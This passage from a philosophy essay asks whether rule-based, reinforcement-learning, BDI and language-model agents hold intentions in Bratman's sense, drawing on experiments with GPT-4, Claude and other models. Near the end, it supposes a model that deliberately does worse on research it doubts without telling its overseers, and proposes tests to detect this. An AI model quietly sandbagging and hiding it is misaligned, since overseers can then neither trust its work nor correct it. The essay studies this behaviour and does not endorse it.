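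The word "policy" is no evidence that such a system has a policy in Bratman's sense, because anything that responds to its situation has a control policy, whether or not it has any general intention. Even the seat belt motor has a control policy, which specifies one action for a closed door and another for an open door. We could also write a control policy for Ruth that lists what she does in every situation, including the barn fire and the phone call in her parked car. The list would not distinguish what she does because of her policy from what she does out of habit or by reflex.

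A learned control policy is more like the player's footwork than her policy of shooting when unguarded. It comes from practice and adjusts to conditions, and nothing in it corresponds to having decided what to do in a certain kind of situation.

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, describe a way to find intentions in a control policy by turning it into plans. Starting from the current state, one follows the actions the policy specifies, assuming that each has its most likely result, until one reaches a state with a higher value than its neighbours. That state counts as the intention, and the actions leading to it count as the plan. Conversely, a set of plans becomes a control policy, though a poor one, if we add "do nothing" for every state the plans don't cover. Simari and Parsons also argue that a planning program and an optimal control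 policy choose the same actions if the program always picks the best goal and the best route to it.

So plans and control policies can produce the same behaviour. But the procedure identifies an "intention" wherever the values reach a peak, even if nothing in the system treats that state differently from any other. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, also based on behaviour. Under it, an agent is committed to a goal if a measure of its intention stays high from some point on, and falls significantly only when the agent believes it has reached the goal or can't reach it. A well-trained website controller might meet this standard without having to rule out any options, because keeping the site fast is nearly always worthwhile.

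### Plans that filter options

Bratman helped design a third kind of system. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the problem that the world may change while an agent is deciding what to do. The design stores beliefs, desires, and intentions organised into plans. It also has a library of recipes, which are treated as beliefs about what works. A recipe becomes a plan only when the agent adopts it.

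The program then works as follows:

1. One component proposes ways to complete unfinished plans, and another proposes new options when the surroundings change.
2. A filter checks each option against the plans the program has adopted.
3. The program weighs the compatible options against one another and adds the winner to its plans.
4. A "filter override" lets an incompatible option through if it meets conditions that the designer has set. The program then reconsiders the conflicting intention, but may keep it.

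The filter saves effort only if running it takes much less computation than fully comparing the options. For example, it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, even if this sometimes lets through an option that conflicts with a plan or blocks one that doesn't.

Bratman and his co-authors imagine a repair robot, Rosie, that sets out to fix a computer display and brings a new picture tube. It then finds that someone has turned the contrast down. Turning it up is incompatible with the plan to replace the tube, but is so much cheaper that reconsidering is worthwhile. In another version, Rosie finds a spare tube that is slightly better than the one it brought. If it ignores the spare, it does a slightly worse repair but may get to its next job sooner. Bratman and his co-authors argue that no design can make a robot reconsider exactly when doing so is worth the time.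 Making a robot less likely to waste time reconsidering also makes it more likely to miss a better option.

Programs with this general structure are called belief-desire-intention programs. According to *Planning Agents*, the first to be implemented was PRS, in 1987. PRS searches a set of ready-made plans for one that will achieve its current intention. In their teaching materials, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) describe the roles of intentions much as Bratman does, and say that agents also track whether their intentions are succeeding.

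A plan-based program for the website would adopt a plan to keep the site fast in November. If it learned that a sale would start on Friday, it would add a plan to start four more servers on Thursday night. If another program proposed rebuilding the database on Friday at noon, the filter would reject the proposal without calculating its benefits. The override might let the proposal through if the database had a serious security flaw.

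The company's objective differs from Rosie's because the program cannot achieve it before the end of the month. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) allows for such cases by defining an intention as a commitment to a target or to a condition that the agent maintains. The commitment has a priority, conditions for keeping and ending it, and a set of permitted behaviours. For the website, the program might keep the commitment until 30 November unless the company cancels it, and might be permitted to add servers but not to switch off the search page.

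The condition also has to tolerate lapses, as Ruth's policy does. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed that an agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or can't. If the goal were to stay under 200 milliseconds in every minute of November, one slow minute on 1 November would make it unachievable, and the program would drop it. The engineers could instead ask for 99 per cent of minutes, which would allow 432 slow minutes, or a little over seven hours.

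### Written instructions and plan files

The fourth system uses a large language model, a program trained to continue text. Other software repeatedly calls the model, gives it text and carries out the commands it writes. The text might include a written instruction to keep the site under 200 milliseconds until 30 November, a plan file listing the next steps, and a memory file noting that extra servers didn't help on Tuesday because the database was slow. Between calls, the model does nothing for the website and only the files are kept.

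This alone doesn't show that the system lacks a standing intention, since the player isn't thinking about her policy when she's on the bus either. But storing an instruction in a file isn't enough, because the software might never open it. The files can function as an intention only if the software keeps giving them to the model and they affect what it writes.

Something also has to call the model at the right time. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes an earlier system in which the time since the last conversation affects what the model writes but does not start the model. The website agent would need a timer or an alarm. Similarly, a person can intend to get up at six and rely on an alarm clock to wake her.

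A timer set for Friday's sale won't help if traffic jumps on Wednesday. Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Large*, point out that an agent that takes in information only while working on a task cannot respond to changes between tasks until they affect a later task. They want agents to keep looking for such changes. They also distinguish tasks with a single outcome from tasks that affect how the agent handles later ones. If a user asks for a report and wants all future reports in the same format, the request contains both kinds. The part about future reports is like a policy in Bratman's sense.

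In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) try to combine a language model with the older design. They argue that language models lose track of their commitments and accumulate errors. If nothing corrects its errors, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time gets thirty steps in a row right only about 4 per cent of the time. Their program therefore stores its beliefs and its current intention outside the model. The intention includes a condition for success that ordinary software can usually check, such as whether the program has recorded a final answer. The model writes a plan, the software checks the result of each step, and the program makes a new plan if a check fails.

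One test of stored plans gave a small model 53 questions that require several steps and tools such as web search. The model answered 13.2 per cent correctly when it had up to three attempts, and 9.4 per cent with one attempt, whether or not it started with plans from earlier runs. One question asked how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon. Without a stored plan, the model looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's speed. With one, it found the right quantities and reached 16.95, but the expected answer was 17, so it scored nothing. Unreliable searches and poor use of tools caused many of the failures, so the scores are weak evidence of the value of storing intentions.

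The program keeps its plans in a file called plans.json, but these are reusable templates, which Bratman and colleagues would call recipes. It records its current intention separately and stops using that record once it has answered the question. Lawton and colleagues leave for later work the parts that would check a new intention for consistency before the program commits to it. For now, the program can follow a plan and replace it when it fails, but little prevents it from adopting conflicting plans.

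### The five roles

If the engineers built all four systems for the website, the five tests would give these results:

| Role of an intention | Fixed rule | Learned control policy | Plan-based program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the question as settled | No, the engineer settled it | No, it trades speed against cost | Yes | Yes, if it keeps following the instruction |
| Rules out incompatible options | No, it considers none | No, it takes the action with the best expected reward | Yes, by filtering | Only if it checks new requests against its files |
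| Works out how to act | No | Only during training | Yes | Yes, in its plan file |
| Doesn't reopen the question without reason | Only because it can't | Only because it can't | Yes, unless the override lets an option through | Uncertain, since any call could reopen it |
| Acts when the time comes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if something calls the model |

The plan-based program passes every test, as expected of a design based on Bratman's theory. Failing the tests was a good reason to deny that the gamer intends to hit target 1, but passing them may not be enough for having an intention. Someone who thinks intention also requires something like consciousness or caring about the outcome can accept the whole table and still deny that any of the four intends anything.

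The language-model agent is the hardest to classify because its results depend on how it behaves as well as on how engineers built it. If it reads "keep the site fast" and then agrees to a Friday rebuild because the latest message sounds urgent, it has the instruction but doesn't treat the matter as settled. Two agents with identical files could differ in this respect.

### When a machine should reconsider

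The 1988 design left open what should trigger the override. In 1990, Pollack and Ringuette tested one answer in Tileworld, a simulated grid where a program earns points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Their program reconsidered its target if a new hole was worth more than the current one by a set number of points. Kinny and Georgeff then tried programs that reconsidered after a fixed number of steps. Programs that reconsidered only after finishing did best when the world changed slowly, while those that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast.

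Comparing points is too narrow a test. Suppose a program has 99 points, needs 100 as soon as possible, and is on its way to a distant five-point hole. If a one-point hole appears nearby, the program should go there instead. The override could compare how desirable the two options are overall, but that comparison is most of deliberation, so the filter would save almost no computation.

A proposal from 2024 avoids this by comparing separate features that the program already knows or can estimate very cheaply, such as a hole's points and its distance. If *d*ᵢ measures how good an option is in respect of feature *i*, the program reconsiders when, for at least one feature,

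*d*ᵢ(new option) − *d*ᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

where τᵢ is the threshold for that feature. If the program is heading for a five-point hole and a seven-point hole appears, the difference is 2, so the program reconsiders if its threshold for points is below 2. It may still decide to keep going.

Suppose the website program uses a hosting company that charges $500 a month and gives a response time of 150 milliseconds, and its thresholds are $50 and 20 milliseconds. One rival charges $430 but takes 190 milliseconds. The program reconsiders because of the price but will probably stay where it is, since 190 is too close to the limit. Another rival charges $455 and takes 135 milliseconds. It is better in both respects, but neither difference passes its threshold, so the program ignores it. The rule therefore makes both of the mistakes that Rosie can make. Any rule that takes less computation than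 full deliberation will sometimes make them, so they are no reason to reject this one.

### The objection from reinforcement learning

Plan-based programs choose a goal and then work out how to reach it. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that Bratman was wrong to separate these steps. According to the abstract, he claims that forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation, and turns a person's attention from ends to means. The abstract argues instead that planning is deliberation. In model-based reinforcement learning, for example, an agent learns how its actions tend to change the world, simulates sequences of actions, and uses the results to choose what to do.

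The evidence comes from experiments in which a first choice affects which options people get later. Suppose option A leads to a blue room 70 per cent of the time and a red room otherwise, while option B has the opposite chances. If the best choice in the blue room pays 0.8 and the best in the red room pays 0.2, A is worth 0.62 on average and B 0.38. If the blue room's payment then drops to 0.1, A is worth 0.13 and B 0.17, so someone who looks ahead will switch to B. People's first choices tend to reflect such changes, so people seem to consider what will follow a choice while making it.

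Simari and Parsons noticed the same weakness in plan-based programs in 2006. To act optimally, such a program would have to select the best intention before considering what achieving it would take. But choosing the intention first also keeps the computation manageable. In *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, they report that control policies consistently did better than these programs in small versions of Tileworld, but not in versions too large to solve exactly.

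Bratman can also accept that people think about means before they settle on an end. Someone deciding whether to fly home on Sunday will look at the fares. His theory requires only that she can decide to fly before choosing between a cab and a bus to the airport, and the experiments don't rule this out. They also don't show what happens after the simulation ends. If she simulates everything again at each step, she doesn't need an intention, but if she keeps the result and works out the rest around it, the result functions as an intention.

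Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, tested whether people keep to a destination in this way. Fifty students moved a figure across a grid to either of two equally good restaurants in as few steps as possible. On the last trial, once a student's move showed which restaurant she was heading for, the computer pushed the figure so that it was now closer to the other one. Thirty-five of the fifty still went to the first restaurant. A control policy that sought the highest reward, with some random noise, did so in none of its fifty runs. The students may just have been avoiding the effort of choosing again, but Bratman says saving that effort is one of the purposes of intentions, so this explanation fits his theory well. A control policy would also persist if its designers penalized it for changing course.

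*Beyond Deliberation* (2026) suggests combining the two approaches. Learning can gradually change how much a plan appeals to someone, even while she isn't thinking about it, but a standing intention also rules out conflicting options before she evaluates them. A process that ranks options only by value can't do this, because she might value an excluded option highly.

The objection also applies to bodily movement, since the same simulation is supposed to cover both getting a drink and choosing the angle of the arm. If so, the player's intention to shoot and the way she places her foot would come from a single process working at different levels of detail. The drift in the cursor experiments is evidence against this, because a single process that chose both the aim and the movement to hit the target should not have produced that drift.

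### Whose objective it is

The company wanted a fast website before any of the four systems existed. With the fixed rule, only the company has an intention, and the system is its tool. The same seems true of the factory systems in *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026). Their objectives are shared records outside any one agent, which the system can register, monitor and retire, so the factory can serve an objective that no single machine holds.

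People can intend to do what others ask of them. If a coach tells a player to shoot early and she agrees, she intends to shoot early, although the idea was the coach's. Where an objective came from therefore doesn't settle whether someone intends it.

But the player can refuse, and she can ask the coach why. The engineers write the objective directly into the plan-based program's list of intentions, so the program never chooses it over anything else. Bratman discusses a related difference in how people and machines hold on to their plans. In Gregory Kavka's puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon and are capable of doing so. The toxin will make you ill but not kill you. The billionaire pays in the morning, so by the afternoon you no longer have any reason to drink. Edward McClennen argues that you should drink anyway,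 because people who stick to such plans get the money. Bratman disagrees, since someone who wants a reason for each thing she does will see that drinking is now pointless.

Bratman suggests, however, that a designer could reasonably build a machine that sticks to its plan in such cases. The designer wants the machine to do well in the long run, and the machine doesn't have to be able to justify its strategy to itself. So a machine's persistence may reflect only its designer's reasons, whereas Ruth keeps to her policy for reasons she accepts. This difference matters to whether an objective speaks for the agent, in Bratman's sense, but less to whether it is an intention.

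Some researchers want systems that supply their own objectives. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) treats this as a problem for future research and proposes leaving agents without instructions to see whether they form lasting goals that suit the situation. But a system that can form intentions at all can form some of its own without choosing its ultimate goal. The company gave the plan-based program its objective, but nobody told it to bring four more servers into service on Thursday night. The program adopted that plan after learning about the sale, and then rejected other options because of the plan.

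## Whether present AI agents act on intentions

The website agent built on a language model was hard to classify because we would first have to test whether it kept to its instruction when later messages suggested doing something else. Researchers have begun to run such tests on real models. Some change a model's circumstances and watch what it does, while others examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

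### What a system does when its aim is secure

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which a system acts, which corresponds to the third of Anscombe's uses of the word "intention". In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light it if something else were going to destroy the car. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

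To state this formally, let π be the control policy a system follows and π′ another that it could have followed. Let *U* be what the system gains, *Y* a set of outcomes, and *W* the circumstances in which we hold those outcomes fixed. The system intends the outcomes in *Y*, in those circumstances, if for some π′

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* fixed in *W* as π would have left it]

and no smaller choice of *Y* or *W* would make this true. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob and the garage is worth 4. Burning the garage gains him 6, and leaving it alone gains him 0. If we fix the payout, leaving the garage alone gains him 10, which is more than 6, so he intends to get the payout. If we fix only the destruction of the car, leaving the garage alone still gains him 0. Fixing both gives 10 again, but the payout is enough without the car, so the requirement that *Y* be as small as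 possible excludes the car.

The definition also counts necessary means as intended. For example, if a robot has to get beans and avoid being switched off in order to fetch coffee, it intends to do both.

We cannot directly observe what a language model gains from an outcome, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that depends only on behaviour. An observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the system behaves differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for a system that does what is best in all circumstances and changes its control policy only when it gains from the change.

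They first apply this test to programs that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One program trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Another program, trained with coins in various places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it.

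Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4. A user said he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew one unless he was allergic. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek medical help. In another exchange, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if he had mentioned an apple.

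The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that explained how to make an explosive. GPT-4 translated it, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the text was about until he mentioned it, or that the mention led it to weigh avoiding harm more heavily against being helpful. Either way, telling a language model that an outcome is already settled also changes its prompt, and the model may be reacting to the new wording. The same could be true of the ambulance example. These are also individual exchanges, so we can't tell from them how often GPT-4 would behave this way.

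Even when the test works, a system can pass it without having an intention in Bratman's sense. The website's fixed rule passes because it would add no servers if the site were certain to stay fast anyway, yet only the engineer intends anything. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. But Bratman's gamer passes too, since he wouldn't steer the first missile if it were certain to hit target 1 anyway. The test can therefore show what a system's behaviour is for, but not whether the system has settled on anything.

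### Finding the way across a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. They gave it a text map of a grid and had it move to a goal one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open spaces to mazes. On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of the model's moves were the best available, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. This suggests that the goal's position guided the model, rather than a bias towards some direction.

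When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, these detours resemble the absent-minded driver's turn towards work. Despite the detours, the model reached the goal in 99 per cent of these runs.

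The researchers then trained probes, small separate networks used to recover information from a model's activations. The probes reconstructed the model's map of the grid, getting about 70 per cent of the squares right. They usually placed the goal close to its true position but were poor at finding walls. On average, 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves were correct on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since there are only four possible moves, but they suggest that many mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid and not from the lack of a goal.

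Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves. It got the next move right 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, when it used activations recorded just before the model answered. It could also predict some longer sequences from activations recorded before the model had reasoned about the grid, getting all of the first five moves right 7 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent for guessing.

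But a probe can find information that a model never uses. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations, the model's moves changed only if they altered every layer at once. They regard the causal link between the activations and the behaviour as an open question. The map also showed the goal at every step, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would keep pursuing a goal that was no longer shown.

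### Planning a rhyme

Research on how a model writes poetry gives better evidence of a causal link. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, describes it in an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#26 Iwan Williams*. Researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model continued with a line ending in "rabbit", and a representation of that word was active before the model wrote the line's first word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model was unlikely to end the line with "rabbit". The representation also influenced the words in between.

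Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found the same kind of planning in many other models. They used 1,050 lines of verse from ten rhyme families. By altering a model's activations at the end of one line, they could change both the rhyme at the end of the next line and the words leading up to it. They also asked 500 questions whose answers were nouns, and found that models prepare for a noun such as "elephant" by writing "an" before it. Even models with only a billion parameters, tiny by today's standards, planned this way.

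These results are strong evidence that models prepare for words they haven't written yet. But such preparation is only weak evidence of intention, because the human movement system also prepares for what comes next. For example, a cook's grip on a heavy pan anticipates her next move, and we don't need to suppose that she has an intention about her grip.

Williams compares such representations with five features of intentions, taken largely from Bratman. Direction, planning and commitment are the most useful here. The function of an intention to put beer in the fridge is to change what is in the fridge, while a belief about the fridge is supposed to match what is already there. Williams finds some evidence of this directive role in "function vectors", patterns of activation that make a model carry out a particular task. For instance, if researchers insert the pattern for finding opposites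 while a model processes "common", the model outputs "rare".

Something can have an effect without having the function of producing it. The heart makes a noise, but its function is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive. Some philosophers think functions always depend on this kind of history. If they are right, a model trained only to predict existing text may have no states whose function is to direct its own writing.

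Williams thinks the case for planning is fairly strong, since the rhyme constrains the words before it. The case for commitment is the weakest, because "rabbit" and "habit" were both active as candidates at the end of the first line, and both seemed to influence what followed. The software also picks each word partly at random, using probabilities the model supplies, so another run might end differently. According to PhilPeople, Williams's paper on the subject concludes that models have representations that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from them in important ways.

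Holton might say that the model had a partial intention to write each rhyme. On Bratman's view, a state that leaves "habit" open is not yet an intention to write "rabbit". I think Bratman's view is right about the individual words, but Williams looked only at states inside the model. Much of an agent's commitment could lie in the text it has already produced. Once an agent has written a list of steps, it reads that list as part of its next input, and it may keep to the list even if it could easily have written a different one.

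### Whether a model can recognise its own words

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another Anthropic experiment, which tested whether a model can tell words it meant to say from words someone else inserted into its response. The researchers showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the answer themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread". They then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually said it was an accident, much as Penfield's patients said that he, not they, had moved their arms.

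The researchers then repeated the experiment, but inserted the pattern of activation for "bread" at a point before the forced answer, as if the model had already been thinking of bread. The model now often said it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes made up a reason. Across 50 random pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then Anthropic's best models. Inserting the pattern after the forced answer had no similar effect.

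So when these models report what they meant, they seem to check an earlier internal state as well as the written conversation. But a model might have "bread" active because it is thinking about bread, without planning to say the word. The experiment also shows how easily a model can accept an intention that someone else gave it. In another experiment by the same researchers, the two best models noticed an inserted concept only about 20 per cent of the time. A model's reports about its own intentions are therefore weak evidence of them. Even if a model did mean to say a particular word, that would be a present-directed intention, which is very different from holding a plan or policy.

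### Whether agents are stable enough

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that models represent the world, since they satisfy most of the leading philosophical theories of representation. In one of their examples, a model was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and researchers could use a probe to predict from its activations which squares were black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether models are disposed to act in the stable way that desires and intentions require.

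Philosophers called interpretationists, including Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these are the best explanation of its behaviour. This makes coding agents strong candidates. Such agents can break a large task into parts, write down a plan, test their work and try something else when it fails. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless give three reasons for caution:

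1. Users give these agents their goals.
2. The agents start each session without any memory of earlier ones.
3. Training may have given them only a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the wording of the prompt.

The first reason is weak, as the example of the player and her coach showed. The second doesn't apply to agents that keep memory files. The third is the most serious, because an intention should survive changes that give no reason to abandon it. If an agent stops trying to keep the website fast when someone merely rephrases a message, the agent probably never intended to keep it fast.

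Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own desires, so a model playing chess today has no interest in the poem it wrote yesterday. This could explain behaviour within a conversation, but an agent that lasts only that long can't hold a policy for all of November. The other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the differences. But almost anything a model does could be an attempt to please someone. Ward and colleagues' test might help, since a model with this goal should behave differently once it is clear that the user will be pleased whatever it does.

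Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, deny that language-model agents are normal agents. They argue that before we can say that a system has a plan, we must be able to distinguish the system from its surroundings, recognise it later as the same system, and describe it without contradiction. Four features of language models make this difficult. A model stores nothing between calls, generates words partly at random, is highly sensitive to small changes in wording, and interacts with the world only through text. Perrier and Bennett accept that memory files help, but an incomplete or altered file can lose or reverse earlier decisions. The original instructions may also have less influence as the text gets longer.

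Some of these features don't rule out intentions. People forget their plans too, and rely on diaries to remind them. Randomness isn't a problem in itself either. A traveller who can't choose between a cab and a bus might toss a coin and then keep to the result. Whether an agent has an intention depends on whether it sticks to its choice on later calls.

Sensitivity to wording and the fading influence of instructions are harder to dismiss, the latter because a standing objective is supposed to guide the work throughout. But agents can have these problems to different degrees, and Perrier and Bennett themselves recommend measuring how stable an agent is before, during and after its use. This seems better than a general denial that agents act on intentions, particularly now that coding agents can keep to a specification through many steps.

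### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein point out that researchers can examine everything inside a language model, which nobody can do with a person. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that such access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding mental states. They criticise listing the typical features of a belief or an intention and then looking inside a model for a state that has them, because very different states can share most of those features.

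Friedman and Duede use Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A lawyer might accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his defence, without believing it. In court, her acceptance guides what she says just as a belief would. We can tell the difference only from her behaviour in other situations, such as whether she would trust him with her savings. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones can't show which of these states a model is in. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to combine internal evidence with tests of behaviour in many different settings. They draw on a similar argument by Krakauer and others about studying the brain.

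The same argument applies to intention. The "rabbit" representation might be a plan, or it might be more like the cook's grip on her pan. It would help to know whether the model finds another rhyme if the user forbids the word "rabbit" halfway through the line. If it did, it would be behaving like the driver who looks for another way into third gear. But behaviour is not enough either. To find out why GPT-4 refused the second request for a translation, for example, we would need to know whether it had recognised what the text was about the first time, which we might learn from its activations.

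### A policy or a learned tendency

The difference between a policy and a tendency would matter in practice if a model did some of its work badly without saying so. Suppose a model does worse on research tasks when its written reasoning contains ethical doubts about them, it never tells the people who set the tasks about this, and the gap in performance grew during training.

The model may have something like a policy of holding back on research it objects to, or training may have given it a tendency to do less when a task has certain features. Either would explain the worse work. We couldn't tell which is right from the model's silence, since people also fail to mention habits they don't know they have. The growth of the gap during training would make the model look more like Owens's walker, who never chose his habit, than like Ruth. But it wouldn't rule out a policy, because a person can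 come to endorse a habit and then have a policy as well.

What distinguished Ruth's policy from a habit was that it controlled what she did. Researchers could look for the same kind of control in a model:

- They could vary the description of a task separately from whatever is ethically doubtful about it. A policy based on doubts should apply to doubtful work under any description, and should stop applying when the doubts have been answered.
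- They could make holding back pointless, for example by telling the model that someone else has already finished the work. If its aim was to prevent the research, it would no longer have a reason to do badly.
- They could see whether the model adjusts its other plans to fit, as Ruth does when she refuses to buy a car without seat belts.

A tendency might pass the first test if the doubts themselves triggered it, but it would be less likely to pass all three. The tests also depend on the model believing what the researchers tell it, so they would be more convincing if the researchers found an internal state that was active across many such tasks and whose removal restored normal performance.

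The link with ethical doubts would give some support to the idea of a policy, because doubts can at least be reasons. But doubts can also affect people's work without their deciding anything. Someone who finds a project distasteful may work slowly on it and honestly believe that she is doing her best. Until someone found out what controlled the model's poor work, it would be best to call it a tendency, which would explain the work without assuming that the model had settled on anything.

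### Whether intentions would give an agent moral status

If an AI agent did act on intentions, it might matter morally for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether it would also have to be conscious. Peter Singer, in *Animal Liberation* (1975), holds that only a being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests. On his view, frustrating the plans of an agent that felt nothing would not wrong it.

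Shelly Kagan (2019) disagrees in *How to Count Animals, More or Less*. He thinks a being with preferences about its own future could count morally even if it had no feelings. Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that artificial systems could have lives that go well or badly without being conscious. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue more cautiously in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that agency is enough for moral status, and that this gives companies reason to take the question seriously now.

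The results about people don't settle this dispute. A driver can signal without noticing that she intends to, but she is conscious and could have noticed. Her case therefore doesn't show that something without consciousness could have intentions, or that such intentions would matter.

Even if agency is enough for moral status, a standing objective is probably not enough for the relevant kind of agency. If passing Ward and colleagues' test were enough, the fixed rule that adds servers to the website would have moral status, which nobody believes. Bratman's five tests are more demanding, but the plan-based program passes them all, and few people would think the company wronged the program by cancelling its objective on 15 November.

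One explanation is that the program has an intention but no desire. Goldstein and Levinstein write that, on one important account, being harmed depends on whether one's desires are satisfied, and that consciousness may also be necessary. When a league cancels a basketball game, the player can no longer act on her intention to shoot early, but this is bad for her only if she wanted to play. Similarly, an objective in a file could organise everything an agent does for a month, and deleting the file could still leave the agent no worse off.

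Long and colleagues also distinguish agents that merely have beliefs, desires and intentions from agents that can reflect on these states and endorse or reject them. An agent of the second kind might have a stronger claim to moral status. It would need to be able to ask whether to keep its objective and to act on its answer. An agent can have a standing objective without being able to do either, and keeping to a plan or planning a rhyme doesn't show that a model can. If a model did poor work on research that raised ethical doubts, it would be rejecting an objective only if the doubts led it to reject the task, rather than just to do it badly.
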